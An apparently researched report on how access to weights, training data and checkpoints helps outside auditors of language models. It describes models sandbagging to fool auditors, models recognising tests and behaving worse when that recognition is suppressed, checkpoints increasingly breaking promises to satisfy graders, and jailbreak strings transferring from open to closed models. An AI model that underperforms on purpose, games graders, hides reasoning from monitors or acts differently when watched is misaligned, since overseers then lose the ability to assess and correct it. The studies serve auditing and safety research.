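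Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models return an error if a request includes a prefilled answer. Anthropic applies the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models. OpenAI labelled its interface for raw text completion "legacy" in 2023 and had no plans to release new models on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the three models that had replaced the older ones on that interface. User sampling requires the auditor to place the marker that opens the user's turn, which an auditor can't do through a chat interface that adds the markers itself.

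Another restriction affects auditors who rewrite earlier parts of a conversation to see how the model continues. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, API customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with their next message. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the request fails if the customer has changed anything before a block. The customer can drop the block, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning, so the test is less like real use. Anthropic added this restriction to prevent distillation, because people had edited conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning.

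An ordinary customer auditing Fable 5.2 is therefore closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than to its 58.0%. Part of the gain between those figures may have come from the helper model rather than the unusual prompt formats, and a customer could still use a helper to write ordinary chat messages. AuditBench tested that combination only with Petri, whose default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and cover few of the planted behaviours. A company could also switch prefilling and text completion back on for an auditor without sharing the model's weights.

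### A game that included harmless models

All 56 models in AuditBench have a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem, in which the auditors also had to recognise models with nothing wrong. A team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) in some tests and three that were harmless. A separate team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest.

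In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, varied the prompts and trained linear probes to recognise deception in activations, but they weren't allowed to train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, and the only one they thought fit to deploy was Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of the tests. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Their score rose to two out of five, which is still below the average of 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin for each model.

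The total hides large differences between types of access.

| Access | Cedar, which held back on many tests | Oak, which held back only on hacking tasks | The three harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicion, after prompting raised its score by 8 points | All looked suspicious |
| Activations, through probes | Clearly raised deception scores on many tests | No usable signal | Some false alarms |
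| Fine-tuning on one correct answer | Full performance returned | Gain of about 35 points, found only after the game | Gains of about 10 points on some tests |

The probes had been right about Cedar, and looking inside the model produced the best evidence in the first phase. But the auditors couldn't tell that evidence from false alarms. The probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and nobody could show that they were measuring deception, so the auditors didn't trust the high scores enough to act on them. AuditBench's agent failed to use good evidence in much the same way.

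The auditors' expectations also misled them. One of the harmless models was in effect a copy of the small honest model they were using for comparison. They expected it to be more capable than the small model, so they mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%.

Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The auditors trained repeatedly on a stronger model's correct answer to one test question. Cedar's scores rose on every test where it had been holding back, and the auditors raised their probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, and without that evidence they changed their correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one. Taylor and colleagues think the method would have shown that Oak was sandbagging too.

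A rise in score after training is an uncertain sign of sandbagging. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors kept calling it a sandbagger. The size of the rise can also mislead. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although Oak had been hiding only 13. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it is enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

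This method needs only a fine-tuning service, so grey-box access is enough. The comparison between phases is rough because the same people worked on the same five models throughout and had more time as well as more access in the second phase. Taylor and colleagues say they can't give statistical guarantees with one team and two sandbagging models.

### Bias that the obvious test missed

The steering-vector audit by Cyberey and colleagues compares methods for finding bias that nobody planted. Its credit task covered four models. In one of them, Llama 3.1, steering and first names revealed a gender gap that stating the applicant's gender missed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each model is to call a loan applicant a bad risk if the applicant is a woman rather than a man. A negative number favours women.

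| Model | Prompt states the gender | Prompt uses strongly gendered first names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

A tester can vary the names without the weights, and this gave the same direction of bias as steering in all four models. Stating the gender instead gave the wrong direction for Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama trained on financial text. Steering didn't find bias in every task. In simulated university admissions and medical questions, both kinds of test gave differences below one point for most models.

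The case for steering is weaker in the mock trial, where all four models showed the conflict between methods seen in Saul-7B. The models appeared to convict Black defendants more often when tested with steering, but convicted them 6 to 15 points less often when the prompt stated the defendant's race. Cyberey and colleagues point out that two steering vectors agreed with each other better than two kinds of prompt did. But both vectors could share an error, and the trial has no third test like the one with names. Each test may also measure something real, since the models could associate a dialect with harsher verdicts and still become more lenient in response to the word "black".

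### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors of real products often start from something odd that a model did and want to know why. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools help with this. They collected unexpected behaviours from open-weight models responding to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum that took two numbers, named max and min. It said the inputs 10 and 2 would give results from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

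An AI agent ran thousands of investigations like this, and the results served as an answer key. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt and judged whether the change would affect the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

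None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone, on either of the two models audited. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools did change some of the agent's answers, but made them worse about as often as better.

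Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When a change to the prompt affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the cause only 0.6% of the time. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that the logit lens mostly detects which facts are present, while gradients detect which facts affect the decision.

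The test excluded gradients, steering and activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues barred interventions because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. That rule was fair for the test, but real auditors have no reason to follow it. Auditors with the weights can intervene on the model's internals, and those with only an API key can still edit the prompt. For behaviours like these, the black-box method of editing prompts is reliable and cheap. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2.

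Asking the model about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved greatly, but a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well. They found no evidence that a model has special knowledge of the causes of its own behaviour. The true explanations in Zhong and colleagues' experiment came from training, and an auditor can't assume that a commercial model will produce true ones.

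### What developers find in their own models

Black-box methods cannot answer some questions. For example, if a model behaves well in a test and never mentions being tested, editing the prompt cannot fully settle whether it recognised the test, because every edited version is also a test. Developers use white-box tools on such questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using these tools to look for unspoken awareness of evaluation, reasoning about how a grader would score an answer, and unspoken negative emotions.

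A developer who finds an internal signal for "this is a test" can check whether it affects behaviour by suppressing it and running the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. An outsider who can only add "this is a test" or "this is real" to the prompt can't do the same experiment, because the model may not believe the sentence. As with steering, the developer needs to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

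These findings are harder to check than the results on planted flaws, and most were reported cautiously, as Karvonen and colleagues note. They also re-examined four cases in which researchers had used natural-language autoencoders to explain strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The tool pointed to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour.

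The tool could still be useful when a clever guesser produces ten plausible causes, because picking out the right one would save a developer a lot of searching. But the agents in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had to choose between plausible causes, and the tools didn't help them.

### Are planted flaws realistic?

Most of the evidence in favour of white-box tools comes from model organisms, which may be unusually easy to interpret. As with the models fine-tuned on risky finance, the subject of the training can show up in a model's activations even when the prompt is about something else. An auditor can then look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. For example, if submarines keep showing up in a model's activations while it discusses gardening, something in its training put them there. The Gemma mistake left no such trace, because its cause was in the prompt.

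In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily tools find a planted habit. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in 61 models with about a billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily tools found the habit would then come mainly from the training method.

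Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average, but their success varied widely with the training method. The rate fell to 16.3% when the researchers gave a clean model the habit by training it on the outputs of a model that already had it. It was only 10.8% for the most realistic of the seven methods, in which they worked the habit into the data for one stage of the model's original post-training. No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to detect across all the habits, tools and base models.

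Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect. Mixing in unrelated training data, a common remedy, didn't reliably make the habits harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. The best results also depended on comparing the model with its original version, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

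The study does offer some support for white-box access. When the subject was unrelated to the habit, the oracles found the habit from activations in a substantial share of cases, while an AI investigator that read ordinary outputs almost never guessed it. But the investigator couldn't choose its own prompts. If it had asked about dinner, it would probably have noticed the Italian food. White-box tools have the clearest advantage when a behaviour appears only in situations that an auditor wouldn't think to try, but these three habits were easy to trigger.

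The exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial model that deceives its users, which is very different from a billion-parameter model with a planted preference for Italian food. Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, the team that prepared the models was trying to fool the auditors and trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing so. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided on its own to underperform might write its plan in its chain of thought, where an auditor with access to the raw text could read it.

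### Will better tools change the answer?

Supporters of white-box access can reply that these experiments measure the tools of 2025 and 2026, while rules about access may last for many years. This reply has some support. AuditBench's auditor ran on a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoders and activation oracles several times before an agent could use it, and they expect further work to improve the results.

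Stronger agents haven't closed the gap. Karvonen and colleagues used much more capable models than AuditBench did and found no benefit. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code about 25 hours and $600 of computing to improve on their gradient methods. It tried 78 versions and gained only one or two points over relevance patching. Stronger agents also improve black-box auditing, because they can think of more prompts and run more experiments, so the difference between auditing with and without access to internals may not grow.

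A more important problem is that these comparisons mostly test one tool at a time, whereas an auditor with the weights can use all of them. Such an auditor can prefill answers, continue raw text, sample the user's side of the conversation and fine-tune on a single correct example, the methods that found the most in AuditBench and the sandbagging game. If a closed model blocks these methods, an auditor with the weights would probably find more than an ordinary customer, even without reading any activations. A developer could give outsiders most of that advantage through a less restricted interface. They would then need the model's internals only for questions that prompts can't settle, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, and for those questions nobody yet has known answers to check the findings against.

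## What can be learned only from training data, checkpoints and training runs?

Suppose the bank's researcher has used the weights to find the neurons that lower Chilean applicants' scores. The bank still wouldn't know what in training produced them. It could be news articles from pretraining, example answers that a contractor wrote for post-training, or the bank's own past decisions. To find out, the researcher needs the training data, the checkpoints or the means to repeat part of the training.

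The weights can't settle the matter because they are a running total. Training starts from random weights *w*₀ and takes *T* small steps, so the final weights are

$$w_T = w_0-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,g_t$$

where *g* is the gradient on the text used at each step and *η* the step size. (Real training software also rescales the gradients.) Someone who downloads the model gets the total, and a great many different series of texts could have led to a model that behaves the same way. A bank balance likewise doesn't show which payments produced it.

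### Models with a public training history

Outsiders can study this history only where a developer has published it. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, was an early project that released training data and code as well as weights. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), researchers have used such models to study how training unfolds, how models acquire concepts and what they memorise. The first *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which text the model saw at each step.

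Its successor, Olmo 3, also includes the data for every later stage of training. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, it scored slightly higher than the Qwen model in mathematics (96.2 against 95.4 on one benchmark) and clearly lower on hard science questions (57.5 against 67.3).

Several newer releases are as open. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and again come with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage. *SwaFlow* (2026), which studies an experimental type of language model, provides 386 saved training states and the exact order of the data, so a researcher can regenerate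 the text used at any training step or resume training from any saved state. But Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are becoming rarer and still trail open-weight ones.

### Was the answer in the training data?

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers, a problem called contamination. Someone who has the weights but not the data can look for contamination using membership inference. They compute the model's loss on each benchmark question and treat an unusually low loss as a sign that the question was in the training data, because a model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on.

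Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured how well this works. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions into web text, then trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on it. They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256, so they knew the right answer for every text. The table shows the best result of four methods on their largest model. The numbers are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

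| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a text appeared only once in the training data, the methods did little better than chance at detecting it. An older benchmark, WikiMIA, made such methods look more accurate because it compared old Wikipedia articles with ones written after the model's training, so a method could succeed by spotting dates. Yet in Hubble models trained on a smaller corpus, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three standard benchmarks.

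A tester who has the training corpus can search it for benchmark questions. Software cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks up each run in an index of the corpus. A match on most of a question shows that its text was in the training data. A failed search is weaker evidence that the question was absent, because the corpus may contain a reworded or translated version. How much such versions matter seems to depend on the material. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrased benchmark questions couldn't answer the originals, but a model trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed personal details.

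A match between a test question and the training data also doesn't show that the model benefited. WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, can be posed as fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice questions. When Wei and colleagues inserted questions into the training data in one form and tested the models on them in the other, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen.

A researcher can also start from something the model wrote and look for its longest passages that appear word for word in the training data. If the bank's model makes an odd claim about Chilean borrowers and the same sentence appears on three web pages in the data, those pages are plausible sources. Ettinger and colleagues point out that people can trace Olmo 3's chains of thought back to training data, which isn't possible for reasoning models whose data is private. However, stock phrases match thousands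 of documents, and the model may have learned the claim from text that words it differently.

Hidden contamination can also mislead research on training. In some reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models, rewards unrelated to correct answers raised test scores as much as rewards for correct answers did. Ettinger and colleagues think this can happen when the test was in the data from an earlier stage of training. They therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for studying reinforcement learning, with training problems they had checked against all the earlier data.

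### Tracing an answer through gradients

Gradients can connect an answer to training text that shares none of its words. One training step on a text *z* changes the loss on some answer *y* by approximately

$$\Delta L(y)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(y)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the gradients for *z* and *y* point in similar directions, training on *z* made *y* more likely. In a toy model with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of (2, 1) for *y*, one training step on a text with gradient (1, 1) lowers the loss on *y* by 0.03, and one on a text with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.01. The researcher repeats the calculation at several checkpoints and adds up the results to get a score for each text. This requires the weights, the checkpoints and the training data.

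The score estimates the effect of one small step, so it leaves out how an early text changes what the model learns from later ones. It can also mislead someone who wants to know how the model would differ without the text. If 100 web pages state the same fact, each may get a high score, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

### When did the model learn it?

A researcher can find out when an ability or a bias appeared by giving every checkpoint the same test. In a hypothetical case, the bank might find that its base model approves Canadians and Chileans equally often, but that the approval rates differ by one percentage point after supervised fine-tuning and by 14 points after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The bank would then examine those pairs for the source of the bias.

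Checkpoints can also show things that have disappeared from the final model. Wei and colleagues trained six small models with the inserted texts confined to one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model hadn't memorised them, although earlier checkpoints had. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Someone with only the final model from the first case might conclude that it was never trained on the texts.

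Comparing checkpoints can narrow down when an ability appeared, but not what caused it. *SwaFlow*'s published checkpoints are mostly 40 billion tokens apart, so an ability that appears between two of them could come from any of those tokens. The developer may also have changed the step size or another setting in the same period.

### Why a causal answer needs a second run

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and a corpus search finds 2,000 of them in the training data. The model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the others. Contamination may not explain the whole 20-point gap, because people copy well-known questions onto more web pages, and well-known questions may be easier. To find out how much contamination contributed, the developer deletes the 2,000 questions from the data and trains the model again.

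| Model | 2,000 questions found in the data | 8,000 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% |
| Retrained without the 2,000 | 74% | 60% |

The difference of 20 points has two parts:

$$\underbrace{80-60}_{\text{observed}}=\underbrace{(80-74)}_{\text{caused by the copies}}+\underbrace{(74-60)}_{\text{easier anyway}}$$

Contamination accounted for only 6 points of the original model's score. Nobody could have learned this by studying that model's weights or corpus, because the 74% is the score of a model that hadn't been trained yet.

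Hubble applies the same idea with less compute. Because Wei and colleagues inserted texts at random, the copied questions were no easier on average than those left out. The last bracket is then close to zero, and the difference in scores estimates the effect. Researchers can therefore answer thousands of causal questions with one training run, provided they plan it before training starts. The inserted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and models trained with only one type of insertion gave similar results, so the experiments barely interfered with one another. Studies of existing models can measure such effects precisely only where the training happened to include some randomness.

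### Removing hazardous biology from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used retraining to study where a model's knowledge of hazardous biology comes from. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, then trained other models of the same design on filtered versions of the data. The strictest filter removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques.

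O'Brien and colleagues dropped nearly a third of the multiple-choice questions because other language models had answered them correctly by comparing the options, without seeing the question itself. They also ran a version of the test that scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them. Guessing would give a score of about 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
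|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. The filter might have removed such practice along with the biology, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, and a gap of nearly ten points remained.

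Retraining also helps with a problem seen in the tampering tests, where fine-tuning often restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid a leading method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, as one would expect if they had never learned it. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on hazardous text for far longer than the suppressed models, in tests of up to 10,000 steps.

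The experiment shows that much of the knowledge came from the removed 8%, but it doesn't show which documents it came from. The filter was designed to remove too much, so the removed text included harmless biology. To fill the gap, the filtered models were also trained a second time on some of the remaining text, though this is unlikely to explain a drop confined mostly to one subject.

### The cost of retraining

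One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips. That is about $31,000 at $2 per GPU hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use. O'Brien and colleagues' compute contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. Removing 20 data sources from that model one at a time would take 20 training runs and cost about $55 million, and commercial models are larger.

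Explaining small differences between models also requires repeated training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares small models from separate pretraining runs on the same data recipe. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, may work on one of these models and fail on another. If a developer removes some data, retrains once and finds that a jailbreak no longer works, the cause may be variation between runs rather than the missing data.

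Checkpoints reduce the cost of retraining when the suspected cause came late in training. The bank's developer could return to the checkpoint saved before training on the preference pairs, remove the suspect pairs and repeat only that stage. Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days, so it cost at most about $440,000, even if it used the whole cluster.

### What a reinforcement learning run can reveal

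The grader that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning may be a program or another model, and either can make mistakes. The model being trained might learn to do what the task requires, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behaviors look the same whenever the grader is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a compact way of writing loops in Python and the user prefers the ordinary way. The other set reverses these preferences. If *r* is the share of the model's programs that use the compact style, then

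$$\text{grader gap}=r_{\text{grader prefers compact}}-r_{\text{grader prefers ordinary}}$$

For example, if the figures were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the user instead, it would be negative.

The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, all taken before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

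The same thing happened in a test of honesty, in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results for two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
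| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who tested the late checkpoint only with documents that favoured honesty would have found it more honest than the earlier one. To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to an open-weight model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On the coding-style test, the trained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

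The method requires only fine-tuning, but measuring the trend requires checkpoints, which normally only the developer has. Because the checkpoints predate safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. They also come from a single run of a model that is now old. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by a member of the team, adds that the results can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The results also don't show which tasks or rewards made the gap grow. OpenAI could test that only by changing some of them and repeating the training.

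Records of a run can help even without such an experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But such records can be inconclusive. OpenAI once accidentally let a grader see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which could teach the model to hide things there. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research agreed that OpenAI's evidence ruled out a huge, easily measured effect. But OpenAI's methods could have missed a smaller effect that still made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Apollo Research now argues that outsiders should assess training runs as a standard part of safety work.

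### How much developers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 AI companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, though part of the drop may come from stricter criteria and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies scored lowest, as in earlier years.

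Outsiders may learn little about a model's training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, gives the company credit for only one of 20 items about data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI described its other data only in general terms, such as public internet text and material from partners.

Two companies that publish their weights also scored badly: DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) looked more closely at pretraining in 41 model releases, using 24 items from the same index. Open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 items, while fully open releases met 16.1. Part of that difference arises because the groups were defined partly by access to data and code.

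Newer models often come with less information than their predecessors. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Meta's report on the first Llama named each source of training data and gave its share, but the later reports that Islam and Zaman examined did not. None of the 41 releases fully reported how much the training data overlapped with the tests. If a model is fully open, outsiders can check for this overlap themselves.

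### Why developers withhold training data

Much of the text on the web is copyrighted. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American courts had not settled whether training on such text is lawful. A company that published a list of the books it trained on would give their authors evidence for a lawsuit, and publishing the text itself would distribute copies of it.

Another reason is that details of a model's training could help rivals copy it or help attackers find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they expect that secure handling could protect what a company shares with evaluators.

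Web text also contains personal information, and European law gives people rights to correct or erase data about them. These rights are hard to honour once thousands of people have downloaded a corpus. But keeping the corpus private doesn't fully protect people, because the model can leak their information. In one Hubble model, an attacker who already knew most of a person's biography could pick out a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy if the biography had appeared 16 times in the training data.

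Xu and colleagues reduced the legal problems by training the first Apertus models only on permissively licensed sources, removing personal information, and applying websites' current opt-outs to pages that crawlers had gathered years earlier. Such work usually needs public or charitable money. The Allen Institute for AI has $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build fully open models and the infrastructure for them.

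Copyright and privacy are strong reasons for developers not to publish their training text. Competition is a more plausible explanation for why they withhold the number of tokens, the mix of languages or the overlap with well-known benchmarks, since these details would not reveal copyrighted text or personal information.

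## Can studies of open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Suppose the bank replaces its open-weight loan model with a closed one, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its researcher can no longer patch activations or compute gradients, but still has the methods used on the old model and their results, including the layer where nationality affected the decision and the neurons that responded to nationality. The bank wants to know how much of this applies to the new model.

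Readers of outside white-box research usually have to generalize from open-weight models to the closed, much more capable models that most people use. Zhong and colleagues worked on Gemma 2 2B, Cyberey and colleagues on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024.

### Reasons to expect similar results

As far as outsiders can tell, developers build the leading closed models from the same kinds of layers as open ones and train them in the same broad stages. Some open models also resemble closed ones because their developers trained them on closed models' answers.

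Several methods have moved from open models to closed ones. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2, an open-weight model, in 2024. A year later Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although far more research effort had gone into them. Hua and colleagues used steering for the same purpose on an open model they had trained to recognise tests.

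The 8% figure is less certain than the fact that steering worked. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse. The successful vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, though Google DeepMind doubts this.

Sparse autoencoders also moved from small models to commercial ones, but their record is more mixed. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, and simpler tools when the researcher already knows what to study.

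Attacks can transfer too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradients from small open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then tried the strings on closed models, whose gradients they couldn't compute. At least one of several strings worked for more than 80% of requests to GPT-3.5, just under half of those to GPT-4 and about 2% of those to Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable.

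Researchers can also use an open model to study a closed model's text. In a study described by Google DeepMind, Jiang and colleagues collected answers from Grok-4, a closed model, and from other leading models. They ran open models on these answers and used sparse autoencoders to look for features that set Grok-4's apart. They found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. This method is good for spotting patterns across many answers, but the activations come from the open model, so they don't show how Grok-4 produced its text.

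### How far behind open-weight models are

A behaviour that requires great ability may not exist yet in any open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of ability, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

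On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

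How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, including a longer lag for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), covers a similar range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions.

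| What the lag is measured on | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| A different general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
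| Hacking, UK institute's tests, reported August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can tune a model for public benchmark questions, or train on them by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to ability on new problems. These estimates also leave out companies' unreleased models. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, guesses that publicly released models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. If so, the leading open model would be six to nine months behind the best internal model by Raschka's measure.

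The lag between closed and open-weight models is still short for research. For example, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can already recognise a safety test, so outsiders can study this ability in models whose weights they have. A bigger problem is that researchers seldom use the leading open models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. Many published experiments use models older or smaller than those.

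Two models with equal scores can also work differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro may solve as many problems as Fable 5.1 but represent nationality differently, or behave differently when nothing in the prompt suggests it is being monitored.

### Differences in post-training

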